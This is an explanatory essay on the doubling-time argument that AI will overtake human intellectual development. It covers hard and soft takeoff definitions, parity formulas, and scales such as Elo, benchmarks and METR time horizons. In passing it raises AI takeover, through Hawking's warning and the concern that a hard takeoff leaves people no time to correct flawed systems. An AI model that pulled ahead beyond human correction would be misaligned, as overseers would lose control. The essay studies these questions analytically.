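# Hard and Soft Takeoff, and the Doubling-Time Argument That AI Would Pull Ahead of Human Intellectual Development

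## What the doubling-time argument and the two kinds of takeoff are

The doubling-time argument is based on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) and human intellectual ability grow. On many measures, AI's abilities double in months, while humanity's double over decades. If that difference persists, AI must eventually match people and then pull further and further ahead. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human is called a "takeoff", which is hard if it is abrupt and soft if it is gradual.

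The argument has no single author. Versions of it circulated at the start of the 2000s, and the fullest recent quantitative version dates from 2025.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. One scale can measure both AI's intellectual capacity and humanity's.
2. Both capacities grow.
3. AI's doubling time is shorter than humanity's.
4. AI's doubling time stays shorter for long enough to close the gap and carry AI past it.
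5. Therefore AI reaches parity with humanity, and from then on the gap widens in AI's favour.

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. A library with 1,000 books and a doubling time of five years holds 2,000 books after five years, 4,000 after ten and 8,000 after fifteen. The growth is exponential because the doubling time stays constant. The library adds more books in each period, from 1,000 in the first five years to 4,000 in the last five.

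The conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The fourth premise is the only one about the future. People can check the others, at least roughly, against current measurements, but nobody can measure how long a trend will last.

Human-level AI is AI that does intellectual work, including research, about as well as skilled people across most fields, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

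Parity, a different milestone from human-level AI, is the moment when AI's total contribution on a stated measure equals that of all the people it is compared with. One AI system as good as one scientist is human-level AI, but it is far from parity with science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, against roughly ten million working human researchers. The AI population would have to double between six and seven times to reach parity. AI can also overtake people on a narrow measure long before it is human-level in general. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that getting the same result with experimental methods would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years.

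MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the argument measures what they call AI research effort, which is the research done by all running AI systems, expressed as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. They estimate that once this effort reaches parity with human research effort, it would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends held, while the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year. At those rates, AI research effort would double in about two and a half months, and the number of human researchers in nearly 18 years. They describe AI's growth as 600 times faster because they compare the annual percentages (2,400 against 4), but the doubling times differ by a factor of about 80. Both ratios are large enough that the third premise would still hold if either were off by a sizeable amount.

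### Earlier versions, and Good's intelligence explosion

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a popular form of the argument in an October 2001 interview for the *Daily Telegraph* (Highfield, 2001). He said that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but that any change would take about 18 years to show its effect, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He concluded that there was a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over.

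The remark had already appeared in a German magazine, and several newspapers garbled it into advice that people should alter their DNA to stay ahead of machines. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published the original wording, in which Hawking's urgent recommendation is for direct connections between brains and computers. The comparison is loose because eighteen years is the time a child takes to grow up, not the time human ability takes to double, and because speed and memory are not the same as intelligence.

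The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a starker version in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*. He estimated the combined computation of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second and treated that figure as fixed. Machine computation was then millions of times smaller but growing exponentially, so he expected it to overtake human computation in the 2020s. If human capacity does not grow at all, its doubling time is infinite, and any sustained growth in AI is enough to overtake it. The second premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Kurzweil said the crossover held "at least from a hardware perspective", and thought that software was improving more slowly. Matching human brains in calculations per second would not by itself enable machines to match human research.

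An older, different argument leads to a similar conclusion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument for what people now often call the singularity, an explosion in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

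The doubling-time argument relies on growth rates, whatever mechanism produces them, so AI could overtake people even if human engineers did all the work of improving it. Good's argument instead relies on a mechanism and gives no growth rates. The two arguments combine if AI systems take over AI research and this shortens AI's doubling time. AI would then reach parity sooner and pull ahead faster, but the five steps above do not depend on this happening.

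### Hard and soft takeoff

In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman too fast for society to respond, classically in minutes to days. In a soft takeoff, this change takes years or decades, and weaker AI changes the world first. Many writers use "fast" and "slow" for nearly the same distinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on regulating AI, treats "fast" and "hard" as synonyms.

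The usual way to draw the line is by duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists the three bands:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

Other sources divide the range differently. Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) calls a takeoff hard if it lasts minutes, hours or days and soft if it lasts perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. In the legal article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a hard takeoff can last months. A three-month takeoff would thus be moderate by Bostrom's bands and hard by the legal article's definition, and it has no clear place in Sarma's scheme. People who disagree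 about whether to expect a hard takeoff may therefore have different lengths of time in mind.

These definitions all reflect a practical concern about whether people could correct design flaws in the first human-level systems. A soft takeoff may leave them time to notice and intervene, while in a hard takeoff they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

Takeoff is hard to classify by duration because someone must decide when AI became human-level and when it became far superhuman. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids both judgements, based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year doubling. "Slow" is relative here,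 since output that doubles in four years grows at about 19 percent a year, which is extremely rapid by historical standards.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this kind of test to the history of the world economy, looking for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It found two possible cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time agriculture began, it doubled in 6,000 years with no earlier recorded doubling in 24,000. Neither case is secure evidence, because estimates of prehistoric output are sparse, and AI Impacts found no clear case in the last five thousand years. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would be very unusual, though perhaps not unprecedented.

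The two definitions of takeoff can classify the same events in opposite ways. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could improve very rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys it, which would make the takeoff hard by duration while world output barely changed. The reverse can also happen. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, even rapid growth in it barely affects the total.

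Suppose AI output doubles every three months while all other output stays constant. When AI output reaches one-fourteenth of the rest, the previous four years of growth have raised the total by only 7 percent. Twelve months later, AI output is sixteen times larger and the total has doubled. The total did not double over a four-year period before it doubled in one year, so Christiano's test classifies the takeoff as fast, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

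Duration suits the doubling-time argument better because the argument concerns what AI can do rather than how the economy has used it. Sarma also stresses that takeoff speed refers to how fast the systems' intelligence changes, not how fast the world around them appears to change.

### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of takeoff often mix up whether human-level AI will arrive, whether it will then pull ahead of people, and how quickly it will do so. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Someone may expect human-level AI within a few years and still expect it to surpass people gradually. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very early arrival date, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Someone else may think human-level AI is generations away but expect a very short takeoff once it arrives.

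Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument separates whether AI will surpass human intelligence from how quickly it will do so. Its three premises cover the arrival of human-level AI, of AI that exceeds human intelligence, and of AI that greatly exceeds it. Separate qualifications give the timing. Human-level AI comes "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step comes "soon after", meaning within decades or years. A reader can therefore accept all three premises and still expect a soft takeoff.

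Wording matters most in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the change in definition, and neither date bears on what happens after human-level AI exists.

The doubling-time argument is mainly about whether AI would pull ahead of human intellectual development. It implies that if AI capability doubles faster than human capability, AI will eventually reach parity and then keep pulling ahead, whether its doubling time is a week or ten years. Estimating when AI would reach parity requires today's starting point and both growth rates.

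A conservative scenario from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows that the conclusion depends little on speed. They assume that AI reaches parity after training runs have stopped getting bigger, and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year over the following decade, or roughly ten-million-fold in total, while the number of human researchers rises by about half. They also argue that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If this means that growth falls from 2,400 percent a year to 24 percent, AI research effort would have a doubling time of a little over three years. Eighteen years after parity, human research effort would have doubled, but AI research effort would be about 24 times as large, putting AI far ahead without a hard takeoff.

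Some of those who expect a soft takeoff accept this. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), thinks AI will probably advance in small steps and spread throughout society, without one project suddenly leaping ahead. Tomasik still expects a point at which humans become "unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking", and sees an early instance in automated stock trading. Power would then have to pass to faster minds, whether AI systems that people trust or digital copies of human brains. Tomasik forecasts that machines will outdo people in the longer run, provided that technological progress continues without faltering.

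That condition restates the fourth premise, which is harder to satisfy in a soft takeoff than in a hard one because AI's growth advantage has to last longer. If AI takes thirty years rather than days to go from human-level to far beyond, shortages, diminishing returns or political decisions to stop could end that advantage first.

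## How two doubling times produce a crossing and a widening gap

How long AI's growth advantage has to last for it to catch up depends on how far behind it starts and on the two doubling times. If both sides grow exponentially, a short formula gives the time required.

### The formula

Let A0 be AI's research effort today and H0 humanity's, and let dA and dH be their doubling times in years. After t years, AI's effort has doubled t/dA times and humanity's t/dH times:

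A(t) = A0 × 2^(t/dA)

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/dH)

Dividing the first line by the second gives AI's effort as a multiple of humanity's:

A(t)/H(t) = (A0/H0) × 2^(t × (1/dA − 1/dH))

The ratio is also exponential, and it doubles every 1/(1/dA − 1/dH) years. Parity is the moment when it equals 1, which comes after

t = log2(H0/A0) / (1/dA − 1/dH)

years. The logarithm log2 counts doublings, so log2(8) is 3 because 1 must double three times to become 8. Parity therefore arrives once AI has doubled log2(H0/A0) times more than humanity has.

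Suppose AI starts at 1 percent of human research effort, the same proportion as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined starting population. Suppose also that human effort grows at their rate of 4 percent a year, so it doubles every 17.7 years. To catch up, AI has to gain about 6.64 doublings on humanity, since log2(100) is about 6.64. Whether and when it does so depends on AI's doubling time.

| AI's doubling time | AI effort as a share of human effort | Time to parity |
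|---|---|---|
| 2.6 months (25-fold a year) | doubles every 2.6 months | about 17 months |
| 5 years | doubles every 7 years | about 46 years |
| 17.7 years | stays at 1 percent | never |
| 20 years | halves every 152 years | never |

With a doubling time of 20 years, AI improves without end and still falls further behind.

In the fastest case, human growth hardly affects when AI reaches parity. If human effort stood still, parity would come only about a week earlier. If AI doubled every five years, a standstill in human effort would bring parity 13 years earlier, after 33 years instead of 46. Mistakes about the starting point also matter more when AI grows slowly. If AI really starts at 0.1 percent of human effort, parity comes less than nine months later in the fastest case and 23 years later in the five-year case.

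After parity, the ratio keeps doubling at the same pace, so going from parity to 100 times human effort takes as long as going from 1 percent to parity. That is 17 months in one case and 46 years in the other.

The difference between the two efforts changes less simply than their ratio. Human effort starts out 100 times larger, so 4 percent growth adds a lot to it. In the five-year case, humanity's lead, counted in researchers, grows for the first 34 years, from 0.99 to about 2.7 times the original human workforce, and then disappears within the next 13 years. Someone tracking only the size of this lead would think for decades that AI was falling further behind.

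If human capacity does not grow, 1/dH is zero and the time to parity is dA × log2(H0/A0). This formula can be used to check Kurzweil's forecast of a crossing in the 2020s, published by Edge in November 2002. Machines started millions of times behind, and he thought the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling in less than a year. Closing a gap of one million takes about 20 doublings, and closing a gap of ten million takes about 23, so at one doubling a year the crossing falls between late 2022 and early 2026. Kurzweil also believed the doubling time was getting shorter, which would bring the date forward. Hawking's comparison cannot be checked this way because he gave no starting gap.

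### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on how the crossing would affect total research effort. They argue that worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year because people do nearly all of it. AI's contribution grows far faster but is still too small to affect the total. If it keeps growing at that rate until it rivals the human contribution, the total's growth rate must jump, and technological progress should speed up too.

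Their 25-fold rate is the product of two trends. Each year, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Their baseline assumes that developers use all these gains to run more copies of equally able AI researchers. They consider this cautious because developers could run smarter systems instead. They think parity is likely within two decades.

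If human and AI effort simply add together, the total at parity is 2 units, one from each side. A year later AI contributes 25 units and people 1.04, so the total is about 26, or 13 times as large. Applying the same growth rates before and after parity gives the following figures.

| Year relative to parity | Growth in total research effort over the year |
|---|---|
| Third year before | 4 percent |
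| Second year before | 8 percent |
| Last year before | 100 percent |
| First year after | 13-fold |
| Second year after | 24-fold |

AI and humanity each grow at a constant rate throughout this table. The total accelerates only because AI, the faster-growing part, becomes a larger share of it. With a five-year doubling time, the acceleration is mild. Total effort grows by about 9 percent in the year after parity, and its growth rate then climbs slowly towards 15 percent a year.

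More research effort does not produce proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ / T^β

Here S is the effective number of researchers, T is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. It is set at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers work only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. In this model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year.

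Growth of 25-fold a year easily exceeds that threshold, and so does the fivefold annual growth in the conservative scenario, which would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten years. AI that doubles every five years falls far short. If its growth continued indefinitely, technology would eventually advance between three and four times as fast as it does now. AI would still overtake people and widen its lead, but without a technological explosion.

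The model also treats thinking as the only input to research. Some experiments have to run one after another, and laboratories need equipment, so extra AI researchers might soon have little to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science depend much less on experiments, and that abundant AI labour could design better experiments and get more out of existing data. They acknowledge that much depends on the model, and in a footnote they describe an alternative, credited to Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises the growth rate to about 20 percent a year. That is still more than ten times today's rate, but they write that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once discoveries also get harder to make.

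### Why 600 and 82 both describe the same growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 600, the ratio of the two annual percentages, depends on measuring growth by the year. Over one month, AI effort would grow by 31 percent and human effort by 0.33 percent, a ratio of about 94. Over a decade, the ratio would be roughly 200 trillion. The ratio rises with the length of the period because compounding adds far more to the faster-growing quantity. The ratio of the doubling times is about 82 whatever the period.

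Which number to use matters for estimating how much AI could slow down before the argument fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that total effort would still accelerate after a hundredfold slowdown holds if the slowdown divides the annual percentage by 100. Starting from 1 percent, AI effort then reaches parity in about 26 years. But if each doubling takes 100 times as long, AI's doubling time becomes 21.5 years, which is longer than humanity's. AI would never catch up, and total research effort would grow slightly more slowly than human effort does alone. The argument holds as long as AI's doubling time lengthens by a factor of no more than 82, which is a wide margin but much narrower than a factor of 600.

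They describe the fivefold annual growth in their conservative case as 100 times faster than human growth, but the two doubling times differ by a factor of 41.

### Bostrom's hardware version

AI can also pull ahead without any improvement in its software. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, imagined a program that matches a human mind and that nobody ever improves. If processors double in speed every 18 months, so does the program's thinking. A few more doublings would produce what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. After 15 years and ten doublings, the program would run 1,024 times as fast and get through a year's worth of thinking in less than nine hours.

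The human side again does not grow, because new chips do not make human brains faster. The comparison is with one person rather than with humanity's whole research effort, and the program starts at human level, so the formula is needed only after the crossing. Bostrom expected progress to speed up further because AI systems would help build better ones, funding would rise, and one system could copy a skill directly from another instead of learning it from scratch.

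Bostrom also used doubling times to estimate when computers would have enough raw power for human-level AI. He put the requirement at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12, so the lower figure was about six doublings away and the upper one about 16. With doubling times of 12 to 18 months, he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain shifts the date by only 10 to 15 years because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings.

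The forecast for the lower estimate of the human brain's processing power came true. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Computers were still nowhere near a human mind in ability, which fits his view that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware.

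Even with a human-level program, faster hardware might not bring proportionally better results. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains on problems including chess, protein folding and weather prediction. Bostrom's claim about speed still holds, since the same program runs twice as fast on a processor twice as fast. But a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster may not discover 1,000 times as much, and if its results improve only linearly, they have no constant doubling time to put into the formula.

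### When the conclusion follows

AI can pull ahead even if growth is not exactly exponential. Its doubling time can vary from year to year, as long as it eventually gains the 6.64 doublings it needs. But its advantage must stay above some minimum. Suppose AI gains one doubling on humanity in the first year, half a doubling in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. AI always grows faster than humanity, but its gains add up to only two doublings, so it rises from 1 percent of human effort towards a limit of 4 percent.

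The effect of a ceiling on AI's growth depends on its height. If AI effort doubles every 2.6 months but can never exceed half of today's human effort, it reaches that limit within 15 months and never catches up with humanity. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's human effort, AI passes humanity as soon as it would without a ceiling, and reaches the ceiling after about three and a half years. Human growth then slowly narrows the gap. At 4 percent a year, people would catch up about 176 years after the start, but that would take ten billion human researchers, more than the number of people alive today. Human growth would very probably hit its own ceiling first.

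Exponential growth must eventually reach a ceiling. Bostrom pointed out that physics limits how much information a given volume can hold using a given amount of energy. Even if a civilisation spread through space, its volume could grow only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows. The premise that AI's advantage lasts can therefore mean only that it lasts long enough, and how long that is depends on the doubling times.

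Some people make the bolder claim that any progress at all is sufficient. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris said the rate does not matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He added that progress need not be exponential. TheJournal.ie reported that Elon Musk said much the same that year, claiming that given "any rate of advancement in AI", people would end up far behind.

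This is false when the human total is growing, as the 20-year doubling time has already shown. Steady linear progress can also fail. Suppose AI adds a fixed amount each year, equal to 20 percent of today's human effort, while human effort grows by 4 percent a year. AI catches up after a little over six years and reaches almost twice the human total after about 25. People then gain on it and are ahead again after 66 years. If AI adds only 10 percent of today's human effort each year, it never catches up.

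Harris compares machines with an easier target, the cleverest individuals, such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Their intelligence is a fixed standard, which any steady rate of progress will eventually reach, provided there is no ceiling below it. Harris meets this condition by assuming that human intelligence is nowhere near the peak of what is possible. Chalmers likewise thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit.

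But progress can continue forever without being steady. Chalmers considers a sequence in which one generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on. The gains never stop, but they add up to only about 21 percent. A system that started at 80 percent of von Neumann's level would never pass about 97 percent. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he suspects that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would lead to a larger gain in the next generation.

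Progress can also slow down without approaching any limit. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supposes that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm. Intelligence then grows roughly as T × log(T), where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Such a system would eventually pass von Neumann, but each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the one before. Once its doubling time exceeded 17.7 years, a human total that kept growing by 4 percent a year would start to gain on it.

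The size of the gap also depends on the choice of scale more than the crossing does. Scales that rank AI and humanity in the same order at every date give the same date of parity, but they can give very different gaps. On a test marked out of 100, for example, AI's lead could grow for a while and then shrink as both approached full marks, even if AI's underlying ability was still doubling faster than people's.

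## What is being doubled: scales for comparing AI with people

To give AI or humanity a doubling time, a scale needs units of equal size and a zero that means none at all. Measurement theorists call this a ratio scale. Length is measured on one, so a four-metre rod is twice as long as a two-metre one. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal units but an arbitrary zero. Going from 1°C to 2°C is as much warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. An ordinal scale, such as a league table, gives only the order.

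### Why "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning

IQ is closer to a ranking than to a scale on which intelligence could double. Testers compare a person's results with those of people the same age and convert the person's rank into a score on a bell curve, with the average set at 100. A score of 130 puts someone in the top 2 percent. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) stressed that such a person is not 30 percent smarter than someone who scores 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. He concluded that no ratio scale of intelligence yet existed.

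Doubling the average IQ of 100 gives 200, a score that about one person in 76 billion would reach if the bell curve held that far out. The score indicates how rare that person would be, and it is twice the average only because of the scale testers chose. If they had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, instead of 100 and 15, the same person would score 1,167, or 2.3 times the average.

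AI systems present the same difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes two obstacles to measuring their intelligence. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Some equate it with what a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet equates it with how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking would not determine which numbers to give them.

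Suppose three systems score 1, 2 and 4 on some scale, so that each seems twice as intelligent as the one before. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 16, and each system seems four times as intelligent as the last. Taking base-2 logarithms of the original scores gives 0, 1 and 2, which turns the doublings into equal steps. All three scales rank the systems in the same order. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) similarly points out that if S is a valid ordinal scale for measuring opinions, S² and e^S are equally valid.

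### Chess on two scales

Ord's example is chess, where Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Leaving draws aside, a player three times as strong as an opponent should win three games for every one lost. The conversion is

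Elo rating = 400 × log10(strength) + a constant

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent of the total score in a long match. A lead of 100 Elo points means odds of 1.78 to 1, or 64 percent. The odds double with every 120 Elo points.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the historical rate of improvement in computer chess at about 50 Elo points a year. This is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth in strength, at 33 percent a year with a doubling time of 2.4 years.

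An Elo rating has no meaningful doubling time. A program rated 2,000 that gains 50 points a year would double its rating in 40 years. If chess officials added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the predicted result of every game would stay the same, but the program would need 60 years to double its rating.

In the Princeton post, the computer scientist Ed Felten defended an earlier claim that chess programs had improved only linearly despite exponential gains in computing power and algorithms. He accepted that the two scales make identical predictions and are equally sound mathematically, and that changing the scale can turn linear growth into exponential growth or the reverse. But he considered Elo the more natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These reasons make Elo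 convenient, but they do not establish that 200 points represent the same amount of skill at every level. Ord thinks it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes the progress better.

### What survives a change of scale

If we measure AI and people on the same scale, switching to another scale that ranks abilities in the same order doesn't change the date when AI matches people. The switch can change the doubling times and whether AI's lead grows after that date.

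In a hypothetical game with no limit on skill, the best AI gains 50 Elo points a year and the best human gains 10. If AI starts 600 points behind, it catches up after 15 years. The table shows their progress from then on. The last column compares their results against an opponent who stays at the level they shared when AI caught up.

| Years after parity | AI's lead in Elo points | AI's strength as a multiple of the human's | AI's lead in share of points won against the fixed opponent |
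|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 31 percentage points |
| 20 | 800 | 100 | 24 percentage points |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 15 percentage points |

All three columns describe the same players. AI's lead grows steadily in Elo and exponentially in strength. In win rate against the fixed opponent, the lead grows at first and then shrinks, because AI soon wins nearly every game while the human is still improving. AI catches up on all three scales, but whether it keeps pulling further ahead depends on which scale is used.

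Ord also points out that if a quantity would become infinite by a certain date, so would its logarithm, which means this conclusion holds on either scale. But whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale, so people can look at the same progress and disagree about whether it is accelerating.

Changing what is measured, rather than the scale, can even change when AI reaches parity with people. A measure that gives more weight to mathematics will put parity at a different date from one that gives more weight to practical judgement, and there is no standard set of weights. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with an imagined bat scientist who rates human vision as astonishing but human biosonar as atrocious.

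### Test scores

Most measurements of AI's abilities are percentages on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A system that scores 60 percent cannot double its score, because the maximum is 100. The same progress can look much larger when measured by errors, since going from 90 to 99 percent raises the score by only a tenth but removes nine-tenths of the errors. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters, while in science even a low rate of breakthroughs could be transformative.

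A percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the system. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model scored 90.5, 61.8, 59.1 and 13.3 percent on four benchmarks all meant to test reasoning.

One way around the ceiling is to combine many benchmarks. The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the scores, much as Elo ratings are calculated from game results. The research group Epoch AI uses a formula of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Harder benchmarks can extend such an index upwards, but its zero and units are conventions, so a doubled score, like a doubled Elo rating, does not mean twice the ability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 initially scored 2.7 on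 Epoch's index and now scores 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

Zhou and colleagues tried to build scales on which ability can double. They rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with zero meaning no demand. They intend each level to mark questions that about a tenth as many people can answer as at the level below. A system's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right, so the scales allow direct comparison between AI and people. They also help predict which unfamiliar questions a system will answer correctly, which an average score cannot do.

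They describe a level-6 question as twice as demanding as a level-3 question, yet only a thousandth as many people could answer it, so we again have to choose between a quantity and its logarithm. They set the levels by a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to later work. Beyond about level 10, fewer than one person alive would be expected to answer a question, so human success rates could no longer be used to set the levels, but the doubling-time argument needs a scale that continues past that point.

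### Time horizon and effective compute

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. This is measured in hours, which have a true zero and can double without limit. But Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence. He compares it to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. A machine that fails once in 100 operations succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 succeeds 99.9 percent. If a machine never fails, its time between failures is infinite, but its success rate is only 100 percent.

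An AI system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, whatever their length. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Ord calls this sort of infinity a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics, because it disappears when someone measures the same thing differently.

Finite time horizons are also hard to interpret as amounts of ability. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a system's horizon doubles roughly every time it completes another 6 percent of METR's tasks. The essay suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. On tasks from maintaining METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired for comparison, but few would call them ten times as able.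 If this explanation is right, exponential growth in time horizon corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability.

Treating time horizon as a direct measure of ability leads to strange conclusions. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so that single update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in AI. Opus 4.6 would also be at eight times human level, because the people METR hired had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half on its tasks. Time horizon is still useful for tracking which tasks AI can do, but matching people on it does not mean matching them in intellectual work.

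Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and doubling it has a definite meaning. One training run has twice the effective compute of another if the other would need twice the physical computation, with its algorithms unchanged, to match it. But effective compute measures what goes into a system, not what the system can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute increased 100,000-fold to a million-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 produced grammatical but essentially meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. The calculation doesn't show whether GPT-4 was ten times as intelligent as GPT-2 or a million times.

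People have no obvious place on this scale either, although there are rough estimates of the brain's computation, such as Kurzweil's. Ord also doubts that unlimited effective compute would be enough for superhuman ability in every field. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off in fields where a computer cannot check the answers.

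### Economic output

Money has a true zero, amounts of it can be added together, and people already use it to value both human and machine work. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, economic measures are the least bad summary of AI's progress, since what customers will pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement.

Value need not rise in proportion to ability, though. The best footballers can earn orders of magnitude more than the rest, but Zinedine Zidane, the essay's example, did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than a typical professional. Abundance can also make a great ability cheap, so a chess program that beats every human champion is free to download. Economic output can therefore have a clear doubling time that differs greatly from that of the abilities behind it.

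### Research effort

AI research effort avoids many of these problems because its unit is the human researcher. *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (2023) traces ratio scales to concatenation, which means adding units together. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Psychologists can rarely do anything similar. For example, two people with an IQ of 100 do not make one person with an IQ of 200. But two equally good researchers supply twice as much research labour as one, even if they do not make twice as many discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore do not have to decide how intelligent an AI system is.

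The comparison has to count productivity gains on both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human research effort depends on the number of researchers and their average productivity, but their growth rate of 4 percent a year covers only the number. Their figure for AI includes gains from better algorithms and more computing power, and human researchers get better tools every year too. If those tools made each researcher 4 percent more productive a year, human research effort would double in about nine years instead of 18. AI's advantage in doubling time would then fall from a factor of 82 to about 41, which is still very large.

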